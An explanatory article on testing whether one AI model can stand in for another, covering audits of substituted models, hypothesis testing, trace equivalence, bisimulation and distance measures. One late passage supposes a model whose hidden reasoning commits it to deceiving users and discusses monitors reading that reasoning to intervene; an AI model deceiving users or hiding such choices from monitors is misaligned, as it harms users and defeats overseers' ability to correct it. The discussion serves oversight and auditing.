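# Behavioural equivalence testing: when can one AI model stand in for another?

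## What would make two AI models interchangeable?

Behavioural equivalence testing means comparing the inputs and outputs of two AI systems to decide whether one can stand in for the other. It uses computer science to define "behaving the same" exactly, and statistics to determine what a limited number of observations can establish. Today the systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the evidence is usually a set of test scores or saved conversations. This evidence is harder to interpret than it looks because a language model often gives two different replies when asked the same thing twice.

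### How one model gives many replies

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. The probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because each new token changes the text used to compute the next probabilities, one different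 word early on can lead to a quite different reply.

The operator can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Operators also usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

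Two services can run the same model and still behave differently. Users interact with the policy of the whole system, which is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next outputs, given its inputs and outputs so far. A transcript, the record of inputs and outputs in one run, is a single draw from that policy.

### Where people claim that two models are the same

Many users reach a model through a company that runs it for them and charges by use, and they have little means of checking that it is the model the company names. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave outputs detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Providers can have ordinary reasons for this, such as storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Resellers have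 a stronger temptation, because they can profit by secretly replacing a flagship model with a budget one, as *KBF* (2026) points out. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints (the addresses where a customer's program sends requests) at three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity.

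The claim also comes up when a developer replaces a deployed model with a new one. People who built products or working habits around the old model want to know whether these will still work. The old service is the reference, and a comparison is possible only if someone kept samples of its output or can still query it.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Outsiders can do the same to a model they do not own by collecting its replies and training a student on them. In both cases, the claim is that the student reproduces the teacher's behaviour, or enough of it to stand in for the teacher.

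### Five claims, from strongest to weakest

"The same model" can mean any of the following.

1. The two systems run the same weights, the numbers inside a network that training sets.
2. On every possible input, the two systems give each output the same probability. Applied to whole transcripts this is trace equivalence; bisimulation, a stricter notion, also matches the systems' internal states.
3. The two systems give each output the same probability on a stated prompt distribution, that is, on inputs that turn up with stated probabilities in a test or in use.
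4. On chosen behaviours, such as how often each system refuses a request, the two differ by no more than a margin that the tester set beforehand.
5. The two systems get the same score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme.

Two operators running the same weights are guaranteed the same output probabilities only if they also use the same temperature, system prompt and serving software. The load on the server can also change the output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, where every reply should be identical. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".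 Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies matched.

In the weakest sense, two models are equivalent if they agree on chosen behaviours to within a margin. This guarantees similar scores on a benchmark only if the benchmark measures one of those behaviours, and the scores may still differ by up to the margin. Sampling can also make a single model score slightly differently on two runs, so "the same score" has to mean the same score on average.

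None of these implications holds in reverse. Two models can have equal output probabilities without having equal weights, as a pair of toy networks illustrates. The first multiplies its input by 3, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by 2. The second does the same with 6 and 1 in place of 3 and 2. Both return six times any positive input and zero for any negative one, so no one can tell them apart from their inputs and outputs alone. Similarly, reordering the units within a layer of a full-size language model, together with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged apart from rounding. The difference in weights matters only to someone who inspects the model's internals or continues training it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights, and the same training step would change the two toy networks by different amounts.

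Agreement on a stated prompt distribution says nothing about prompts outside it. Imagine two models that match on every English prompt, while one of them answers Welsh questions in English. A test made up of English prompts will find them identical however long it runs. The algebra makes the same point. Gao and colleagues write the hypothesis of equality as

π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x),

where π(x) is the probability that the test draws prompt x, and P and Q are the probabilities that the two systems answer x with y. For a prompt that the test never draws, π(x) is zero and the equation holds whatever the two systems would have answered. Their audit contains a plausible real case. The service of the company Fireworks for Llama-3.1 8B passed on prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph, and failed on coding and chat prompts.

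A match within a margin is weaker still, because it covers only what the tester measured. Suppose a company allows a difference of two percentage points in refusal rates. The old model refuses 4% of customers' requests and the new one refuses 5%, so the new one passes. But if the old model writes in paragraphs and the new one in bulleted lists, their output distributions are far apart, and a customer may notice from the first reply. Unmeasured differences can also be more serious than layout. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that keeps the teacher model's main answer but leaves out the cautions.

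Equal benchmark scores are the weakest evidence that two models are interchangeable. Suppose one model gets questions 1 to 80 right on a 100-question test and another gets questions 21 to 100 right. Both score 80%, but on 40% of the questions, a share engineers call churn, one is right and the other is wrong. A user who relied on the first model for questions 1 to 20 would find that the second fails every time. Models with equal scores can also reach the same result in different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, ask the reader to picture two negotiators who obtain the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. In Gao and colleagues' data, some pairs of systems had similarly low scores on a coding test, but one system wrote faulty code and the other wrote strings of nonsense. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026)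 notes that a distilled student model may do well on its tasks while its probabilities still differ substantially from its teacher's.

### For which use, to which observer, on which inputs

Which of the five claims someone needs depends on what they want the model for. A researcher who publishes results under a model's name needs the named weights, or at least their output distribution, because otherwise the results describe a different system. A developer who replaces an old model needs particular behaviours to stay within bounds, but seldom wants an identical output distribution, because the new model is supposed to be better at something. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) draws a similar distinction in the related debate over whether language models can replace specialised machine-learning systems. It treats comparable predictive performance as one sense of "replace", which a system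 can meet while failing in statistical, computational or practical respects.

The verdict also depends on the observer. Hasan accounts for this with a definition adapted from cryptography, which takes the form of a game. A hidden coin toss decides whether the teacher or the student will answer. An observer sends at most q prompts, works within a computing budget t, and guesses which of the two replied. The observer's distinguishing advantage is the distance between its success rate and one half, the rate for blind guessing. The student counts as indistinguishable if no observer in a stated class gains an advantage above a small number ε on a stated prompt distribution. A student that passes with one q, class of observers or prompt distribution may fail with another, so "indistinguishable" has no definite meaning without these details.

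Observers differ most in what they can access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the person also has the weights and internal activations, and can compare files to check whether two models have equal weights. Grey-box access lies in between, and its definition varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts a partial view of the model's workings as grey-box, including the probabilities from which the software samples. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a business that deploys someone else's model. Customers and outside regulators mostly have black-box access.

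Such access also limits what testers can conclude from a mismatch. A lower score or an odd refusal may come from a substituted model, a different system prompt or an unstable server. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only where the outputs match the fingerprint of a specific other model, and they treat even this as support, not proof.

### What ten coin tosses can tell

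An observer with black-box access sees a model's sampled outputs and has to infer the probabilities behind them. Someone who suspects that a coin is biased has the same problem, and Orloff and Bloom (2022) use a coin to explain the standard method in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I*, notes for an MIT course. The tester starts with a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the coin is fair, and keeps it unless the data are strong evidence against it. Before tossing the coin, the tester decides to toss it ten times and reject the null hypothesis if heads comes up 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 times.

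A fair coin produces one of these results with probability 0.11. This is the test's significance level, the probability that it reports a difference when there is none. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference, which depends on the size of that difference. The power is 0.384 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but only 0.18 for one that lands heads 60% of the time.

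Now let heads stand for a refusal. An old model refuses a borderline request half the time, and its replacement refuses it 60% of the time. A tester who knows the old rate and collects ten replies from the new model will miss the change 82% of the time. More data helps, though slowly. With 100 replies and a rule that reports a change at 40 or fewer refusals or at 60 or more, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.06 and the power rises to about 0.54, so the test still misses the change nearly half the time.

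Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. Even five heads in ten tosses would not prove a coin fair, because a fair coin gives that result with probability 0.246 and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives it almost as often, with probability 0.201. The same applies when the null hypothesis is that two models behave alike. A small test will often fail to reject it even if the models differ, so "no significant difference" may reflect only a shortage of data.

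The choice of null hypothesis is open to argument. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *API-TAIL* that honest providers serve one model in many legitimate ways. An auditor who wants to avoid accusing them falsely therefore needs a null hypothesis that allows a set of distributions. A developer who wants positive evidence of equivalence must instead start from the null hypothesis that the models differ by more than the equivalence margin, and collect enough data to reject it.

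## When do two stochastic systems count as behaving the same?

Even with unlimited data, a tester needs a definition of "the same" to say whether two models behave the same. Decades before the first large language models, computer scientists developed several exact definitions for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. They later extended these definitions to systems that behave randomly. The definitions differ in how closely the hidden workings of two systems have to match.

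A small example illustrates the disagreement. Two chat programs each send "hello" and then one more reply, either formal or casual. System A tosses a fair coin before sending "hello", keeps the result hidden, and later replies in the style the coin picked. System B tosses its fair coin after sending "hello". With either program, a user sees "hello" followed by a formal reply half the time and a casual reply the other half.

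### States, labels and probabilities

A labelled transition system consists of states and labelled arrows between them. A state contains everything about the system at one moment that affects what it may do next. An arrow's label is what an outsider sees when the system moves along that arrow. A transition system lists the possible moves but not their probabilities.

A labelled Markov chain adds probabilities to the moves between states. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states S, a finite set of labels L, a function ℓ that gives each state its label, and a function τ, where τ(s, t) is the probability of moving from state s to state t. The labels now belong to the states instead of the arrows, but this only changes how they are recorded. The next move depends only on the current state, so that state must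 include anything from the past that affects later behaviour.

In the chain for system A, the start state leads to either hello-formal or hello-casual, each with probability 1/2. Both states carry the label "hello", so an outsider cannot tell them apart, but hello-formal always leads to a formal reply and hello-casual to a casual one. In the chain for system B, the start state always leads to a single state, hello-open, which then leads to a formal or a casual reply, each with probability 1/2.

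A trace is the sequence of labels an outsider sees. To find its probability, one multiplies the probabilities along each path that produces it and adds the results. For "hello, formal", this gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 for system A and 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for system B.

### Trace equivalence

Two systems are trace equivalent if every finite trace has the same probability in both. A and B satisfy this, since each produces "hello, formal" and "hello, casual" with probability 1/2. Trace equivalent systems also give the same probability to any event that an outsider could describe in terms of labels, including events with no time limit, such as "the system eventually refuses". Kiefer and Tang (2020), in *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, note that two systems are trace equivalent exactly when their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to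 any one event, is zero.

When the transition probabilities are known, a computer can check trace equivalence in polynomial time, even though there are infinitely many traces. Each trace has a column of numbers giving the probability of producing it from each state. If the two chains have n states between them, at most n of these columns can be linearly independent, and every other column is a weighted sum of those. Two systems that agree on all traces of up to n − 1 labels therefore agree on all traces. A tester cannot run this check on a language model through its interface, because the transition probabilities are unknown and a model that reads thousands of tokens has a separate state for every text of that length.

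Chatbots also take inputs, so two chatbots are trace equivalent if, for every sequence of inputs, each sequence of outputs has the same probability under both chatbots.

### Bisimulation

Trace equivalence ignores when a system makes its choice. Around 1980 the computer scientist Robin Milner was developing a theory of communicating programs, and he wanted a stricter comparison that also took account of what each program could still do at every point. He built up his first version in rounds. David Park had an idea about this version while living in Milner's house and reading his book, as Milner recalls in a passage quoted in Alcatel-Lucent's memorial slides, *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011). Park's formulation, published in 1981, is the one used today. Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011) shows that logicians and set theorists discovered the same idea independently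 at about the same time.

Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen define a bisimulation as a way of pairing states that meets two conditions. If p is paired with q and p can move to p′ with label a, then q must be able to move with label a to some q′ paired with p′. The same must hold with p and q exchanged. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them.

Systems A and B fail this test even if we ignore the probabilities. After "hello", system B is in a state from which both manners are possible. System A cannot match this, because its hidden coin has already ruled out one of them. A lecture script from RWTH Aachen uses a pair of systems with the same shape to prove that trace equivalence does not imply bisimulation.

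Probabilities make the pairing more delicate. Suppose a third program is like system B but has two interchangeable "formal" states, each reached with probability 1/4. No single arrow in it matches B's arrow of probability 1/2, yet the difference is mere wiring. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, therefore compared total probabilities over groups of equivalent states. Their bisimulation is an equivalence relation R, which divides the states into classes. Whenever R relates s and t, the following must hold:

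ℓ(s) = ℓ(t), and τ(s, C) = τ(t, C) for every class C.

Here τ(s, C) is the probability that the state after s is in C. If the system takes inputs, the condition applies to each input separately.

To find the classes, an algorithm first groups all states that have the same label. It then splits any group whose members have different total probabilities of moving to some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. For the two chat programs, the three "hello" states begin in one group. Hello-formal moves to the formal replies with probability 1, hello-casual with probability 0 and hello-open with probability 1/2, so the algorithm separates all three. It then separates the two start states, because A's moves to hello-formal with probability 1/2 and B's never does, so the two programs are not bisimilar.

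Bisimilar systems are always trace equivalent. Related states have the same label and move to each equivalence class with the same probability, so if related states give every trace of a given length the same probability, they also do so for traces one label longer. The coin example shows that trace equivalent systems are not always bisimilar.

### Between the two: tests and formulas

There are many intermediate notions of equivalence. *Fair Testing* remarks that no single notion of observable behaviour is canonical, because each depends on how one formalises observation. Rob van Glabbeek's survey *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* finds fifteen distinct notions of equivalence for a basic class of processes, and illustrates them with experiments in which someone presses buttons on a machine.

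The best-known intermediate notion is the testing equivalence of Rocco De Nicola and Matthew Hennessy. *A unifying approach to probabilistic testing equivalences* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an observer program runs alongside the system and can perform a special action to report success. The system "may" pass an observer's test if some run succeeds, and "must" pass if every run succeeds. Two systems are testing equivalent if they have the same may and must results for every observer. For systems without probabilities, *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, 2014) places testing equivalence between trace equivalence and bisimulation. It distinguishes some systems that trace equivalence treats as the same, but not all those that bisimulation distinguishes.

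To see what a test can add, suppose we change the example so that the user requests a manner of reply after "hello", and a program that cannot comply falls silent. An observer waits for "hello", asks for a formal reply and reports success when one arrives. System B passes every time, while system A passes only if its hidden choice was formal. A list of completed exchanges would be the same for both programs, because silence leaves no entry. A transcript that records silence already shows the difference. Chatbots usually refuse in words, so for them a complete transcript captures most of what this kind of testing adds to trace equivalence.

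Tests of stochastic systems compare their probabilities of success. Kwiatkowska and Norman count two processes as equivalent if they pass every test with the same probability, and find that this relation is still coarser than probabilistic bisimulation.

Hennessy and Milner described bisimulation in another way, through a simple logical language. Its formulas combine "true", "and" and "not" with statements of the form ⟨a⟩φ, which means that the system can move with label a to a state where φ holds. If each state has only finitely many moves for each label, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. A system that is not bisimilar to another therefore always differs from it in some property that one can write down. For the chat programs without their probabilities, one such formula is

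⟨hello⟩(⟨formal⟩true ∧ ⟨casual⟩true).

It means that after some "hello" both manners remain open, which is true of B and false of A.

Larsen and Skou adapted the logic to probabilities by attaching a number q to each move and requiring the probability of reaching a state where φ holds to exceed q. In the coin example, one such property is "with probability above 0.9, the program sends 'hello' and reaches a state where a formal reply has probability above 0.4". B has this property because it always reaches such a state, but A does not, because it reaches one only half the time.

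### What a tester gains by copying the state

Bisimulation compares hidden states, so it is natural to ask whether any experiment could detect a failure of it. van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, answer this for a tester who faces a black box with buttons, but who can also save its state and restore it later, or equivalently make copies and experiment on each. They allow three kinds of test:

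- do nothing and succeed
- press a button and, if it goes down, carry on with another test
- copy the current state, run one test on each copy, and succeed if both succeed

They prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when both pass every such test with the same probability. Without the copying step, the tests are ordinary traces, which cannot distinguish A from B.

Suppose a tester waits for "hello", copies the program's whole state and runs five continuations from it. With system A, every copy contains the same hidden choice between formal and casual, so the five replies always match in manner. With system B, each copy makes that choice separately by tossing a fair coin. The replies are all formal with probability 1/32 and all casual with probability 1/32, so they match with probability 1/16. Otherwise the tester sees a mismatch, which rules out system A.

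Replaying the visible text does not have the same effect. If the tester pastes "hello" into five new sessions, the hidden choice of manner is not carried over, so System A draws again in each one. The word "hello" does not reveal which manner it drew before.

| What the tester does | Chance that all five manners match in A | Chance that all five manners match in B |
|---|---|---|
| Holds five fresh conversations | 1/16 | 1/16 |
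| Continues the text "hello" in five new sessions | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Copies the full state after one "hello" and continues it five times | 1 | 1/16 |

Copying a program's state can help distinguish systems that single continuations cannot. Let p be the probability of a formal reply, given the program's full state after "hello". In system A, p is 1 or 0 with equal probability, while in system B it is always 1/2. A single continuation is formal with probability equal to the average of p, which is 1/2 in both systems. Two continuations of the same state are both formal with probability equal to the average of p², which is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. Van Breugel and colleagues use the same numbers in their example.

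Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, turn this idea into a proof for systems with finitely many states. They first construct a test that the hidden classes of states pass with different probabilities a₁, …, aₙ, setting aside any class that always fails it. Let xᵢ be the difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to class i. If no test tells the systems apart, then running the test on m copies shows that

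a₁ᵐx₁ + a₂ᵐx₂ + … + aₙᵐxₙ = 0 for every m from 1 to n.

Because the aᵢ are all different and positive, these n equations have only one solution, in which every xᵢ is zero. Each of these classes therefore has the same probability in both systems. Repeating the argument for the classes set aside gives Larsen and Skou's condition.

Researchers disagree about whether a tester should be able to copy a system partway through a run. Bernardo and colleagues object to some standard forms of testing because they implicitly copy intermediate states, which can lead to questionable estimates of the probability of success. With software, an operator can make such a copy by saving a running program's memory and restarting from it, but a customer usually cannot.

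Even the operator has to decide what belongs to the state. Computers calculate "random" numbers from a stored number called the seed. If a copy includes the seed, system B will also reply the same way all five times, because the seed already determines the coin toss. The comparison with A makes sense only if each copy gets fresh random numbers.

### When the transcript is the whole state

With fixed weights, settings and system prompt, a basic language model computes the probabilities for the next token only from the text so far. Its state is therefore the visible transcript, and it makes no hidden random choices. For two systems of this kind, trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide.

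To see why, write x₁, x₂, … for the inputs and y₁, y₂, … for the outputs, which may be whole replies or single tokens. A system cannot know future inputs, so the probability of its outputs is a product of one factor per step:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) × … × P(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ).

Dividing this by the same expression for the first n − 1 steps leaves only the last factor:

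P(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) / P(y₁, …, yₙ₋₁ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If a second system Q is trace equivalent to P, both terms on the right are the same for Q, so the left side is too. The two systems therefore have equal next-output probabilities at every point they can reach. Pairing each state of P with the state of Q that has the same transcript gives a bisimulation, because paired states give every output the same probability, and each output leads to another pair by extending both transcripts in the same way.

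The argument covers only transcripts with a nonzero probability. For any other transcript it would require dividing by zero, so the systems may differ there. This matters if a service lets users write the beginning of the model's reply, because they can then put the model into situations it would never have reached by itself. Such text counts as an input, and the two systems must also behave the same when given it.

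Many AI services keep some information hidden. A model may reason in text that the user does not see, or store notes about the user between conversations. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may keep files. System A could be a model whose hidden reasoning commits it to a formal style before the first visible word. The load-dependent rounding that Thinking Machines measured is a minor case, since other customers' requests affect the reply but do not appear in the transcript.

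The division above remains valid for systems with hidden states, but it gives the probability of the next output averaged over all the hidden states that fit the transcript, which may differ from the probability in the system's actual state. After "hello", the average probability of a formal reply is 1/2 in both A and B. This is also the probability in the actual state of system B, but no state of system A gives a formal reply with probability 1/2.

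### Adaptive questioning

A skilled interviewer chooses each question in the light of the previous answers, and one might expect this to reveal something that a fixed questionnaire misses. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context* (2017) allows for it by letting a rule choose each input at random on the basis of past observations. Let T(xₙ | x₁, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) be the probability that the tester sends input xₙ after seeing everything before it. The probability of a complete transcript is then

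[T(x₁) × T(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × … × T(xₙ | x₁, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] × [P(y₁ | x₁) × … × P(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ)].

The first bracket depends only on the tester. The second is the probability of the outputs given the inputs, which is the same for trace-equivalent systems. Every transcript, and every verdict the tester could base on it, therefore has the same probability whichever system is answering. In Hasan's guessing game, the observer would have no advantage, however many questions they asked or however much computing power they had. Bourdonov and Kossatchev, in *Formalization of a Test Experiment—II*, state the general principle that a tester who presses buttons and watches a screen can learn nothing about a system beyond its set of traces.

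The result also holds for a tester who has many conversations and plans each one after reading the last, provided that every conversation starts afresh. If the service keeps information about a user between conversations, the "transcript" has to be that user's whole history with the service.

When two systems are not trace equivalent, adaptive questioning can find the difference much faster than a fixed script. For example, suppose two customer-service bots each begin by issuing a random six-digit case number. They behave identically unless the customer quotes the number back, in which case one of them reveals a stranger's file. A script with a fixed second message would match the number at most about once in a million conversations, but a tester who reads the number and repeats it would find the fault in the first conversation.

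### Which notion fits which use

Customers and outside auditors see only transcripts, so trace equivalence is the strongest relation that matters to them. It is also the right relation for privacy. Kiefer and Tang mention anonymity as an application. If a system's traces have the same probabilities whoever is using it, an eavesdropper cannot learn who the user is.

Bisimulation is useful to people who can work with a system's states. Engineers who verify a probabilistic system can merge bisimilar states to keep the number of states manageable without changing the system's behaviour. The verification tools PRISM and Storm both do this. An operator who saves an agent's state halfway through a task and restarts from it several times would notice whether the agent had already made a hidden choice. A "regenerate" button lets users do the same if the service keeps the hidden reasoning and redoes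 only the last reply.

Hidden choices also matter to anyone who monitors a model's reasoning. In system A, a monitor that reads the hidden text after "hello" can predict the manner of the reply and could intervene before it appears, but in system B there is nothing to read yet. If the choice were between helping users and deceiving them, the operator would have good reason to care about this difference, even though both systems would deceive the same number of users if nobody intervened.

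For most replacements, however, bisimulation is too strict. Suppose a company replaces system A with system B in a service where users can neither copy the state nor see the hidden choice. No user could detect the change, but the two systems are not bisimilar. Hermanns, Krčál and Křetínský (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation*, argue that the standard definition separates many states that are indistinguishable in practice, particularly when an observer has only partial information. They propose comparing probability distributions over states instead. An observer who has just seen "hello" from system A believes it is equally likely to be in hello-formal or hello-casual. On their definition, this mixture is bisimilar to the single state hello-open, so A and B count as equivalent. Cleaveland and Hennessy, in *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence*, take a related approach by transforming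 the systems so that testing equivalence between the originals becomes a form of bisimulation between the new ones. This lets them reuse bisimulation algorithms to check testing equivalence.

All of these notions depend on exact probabilities. If B's coin lands formal with probability 0.501, the programs are no longer even trace equivalent. Fatmi and colleagues ask which states are robustly equivalent, meaning that they remain equivalent however the probabilities on existing arrows change, as long as no arrows are added. For single states, the robust versions of trace equivalence and bisimulation are the same relation, and states that remain equivalent under every sufficiently small change remain equivalent under all changes. Two different states are robustly equivalent only if they have the same label and every possible successor of one is robustly equivalent to every possible successor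 of the other. Even two separate copies of system B fail this test, since someone could alter one coin and leave the other alone. Separately trained language models would have to agree on every reachable next-token probability to be exactly equivalent, so a practical comparison has to measure how much they differ.

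## How is the distance between two nearly equivalent systems measured?

A change of 0.0001 in a single probability breaks exact equivalence, although no ordinary user would notice it. Storing a language model's weights at lower precision slightly shifts many next-token probabilities, so a compressed copy will rarely be exactly equivalent to the original.

In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) object to exact equivalence because the probabilities in a Markov decision process usually come from experiments or estimates. In their example, two states can each lead to a third, which is the only one with a reward. If the reward is zero, the two states are bisimilar. If it is even slightly positive, they are bisimilar only when they reach the third state with exactly the same probability. A distance avoids this jump because it changes gradually with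 the probabilities.

### The best guess at which system is answering

The total variation distance between two systems P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here an event E is any set of transcripts, and

d(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|,

where the maximum runs over all events E and the sum over all single transcripts w. The event with the largest difference contains every transcript to which P gives at least as much probability as Q. P's excess on that event equals its shortfall on all other transcripts, because both systems' probabilities add up to 1. The sum counts this amount twice, hence the factor of one half.

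In Hasan's guessing game, a fair coin toss decides which system answers. Suppose the observer sees one transcript and guesses P if it belongs to E and Q otherwise. The chance of being right is

½ P(E) + ½ (1 − Q(E)) = ½ + ½ (P(E) − Q(E)).

The best choice of E makes the last bracket equal to the distance d, so the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + d/2. An observer who sees one transcript therefore has a distinguishing advantage of at most d/2, and an observer with limited computing power may not reach that limit.

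Suppose P gives 50% formal replies, 30% casual replies and 20% refusals, while Q gives 45%, 30% and 25%. The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05. An observer who guesses Q after a refusal and P otherwise is right 52.5% of the time, and no strategy does better.

For systems that take inputs, the distance also depends on how the inputs are chosen. On a fixed prompt distribution, it is the average distance across prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. If two models answer one prompt in 10,000 completely differently and all others identically, their average distance is 0.0001. An evaluator worried about hostile users would instead use the largest distance that any way of choosing inputs can produce.

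### Small differences over a long reply

A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that after any given text, the next-token probabilities of P and Q are at most ε = 0.001 apart in total variation. Imagine running both systems side by side and linking their random draws so that they choose the same token as often as possible. While their texts agree, they can choose the same next token with probability at least 1 − ε, so after k tokens the texts still agree with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Only runs in which the texts differ can make an event more probable in one system than in the other. Therefore

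d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For 1,000 tokens, the limit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. At that distance, an ideal observer would guess correctly 82% of the time.

Whether the distance grows this far depends on how the systems differ. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) describes a case that reaches the limit, in which one system has probability ε at each step of doing something the other never does. For example, suppose one model replaces one token in 1,000, on average, with a symbol the other never produces. The symbol appears at least once in 1,000 tokens with probability 0.63, and a single appearance identifies the model.

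Two other models might choose between the same two words at every step, one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the other with 0.501 and 0.499. The distance at each token is again 0.001. Over 1,000 tokens, the average count of the first word rises only from 500 to 501, while chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so the distance after 1,000 tokens is about 0.025.

| Tokens | Distance when one model sometimes writes an odd symbol | Distance when one model slightly favours a word |
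|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.08 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence tells these two cases apart. It is the average, over transcripts written by P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each transcript is under P than under Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)).

The probability of a transcript is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The divergence over a whole reply is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each token. If this average is 0.0001 per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 0.1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the total variation distance:

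d ≤ √(KL/2) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

This limit is lower than 0.63 because a divergence of 0.0001 per token rules out the odd symbol at a rate of one in 1,000. If Q writes the symbol at that rate and P never does, the divergence is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 per token, which is ten times too high. The divergence between the two models that differ slightly in their choice of word is about 0.000002 per token.

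When a difference is small in proportion to the probabilities themselves, the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Random variation makes such differences hard to detect. Over k tokens, the shift in the word count grows in proportion to k and the random variation in proportion to √k, so the distance between the transcripts at first grows only roughly in proportion to √k. For example, a divergence of 0.0001 per token can correspond to a distance of 0.007 per token. That distance alone implies only that the total distance over 1,000 tokens is at most about 0.999, whereas the divergence implies that it is at most 0.22.

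The divergence also has drawbacks. Swapping P and Q changes its value. If P is the model that writes the odd symbol, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, although the distance over 1,000 tokens is still 0.63. Pinsker's inequality also becomes useless once the total divergence reaches 2, which takes 20,000 tokens at 0.0001 per token. The average at each token must be over texts that P writes, because an average over other texts, such as web pages, does not limit how far the two systems' replies can differ.

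### Approximate bisimulation

The argument about linked draws relied on the visible text determining the next-token probabilities. Bian and Abate extend it to systems with hidden states by relaxing bisimulation, the matching of states described earlier. Matched states must still have the same label, but the probabilities of their moves may differ slightly. If one state moves into some set of states with probability p, its partner must have probability at least p − ε of moving into states matched with that set. If the start states of two systems match in this way, the distance between their transcripts after k steps is again at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

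This limit can be far above the actual distance between a particular pair. For example, the two chat programs that toss a coin before or after "hello" do not match for any ε below ½, yet the distance between their transcripts is zero.

The exact wording of the definition matters because small differences can add up along a chain of states. In a chain of 1,001 states, for example, the probability of a refusal can rise by 0.001 at each step, from 0 in the first state to 1 in the last. Some earlier definitions compare only the probabilities of entering whole groups of linked states. Under such a definition, all 1,001 states form one group, so a system that moves to the first state counts as close to one that moves to the last. Bian and Abate prove that such systems can differ completely after two steps, however small ε is. For the same reason, a series of updates can produce a model very different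 from the original, even if each version is close to the one before.

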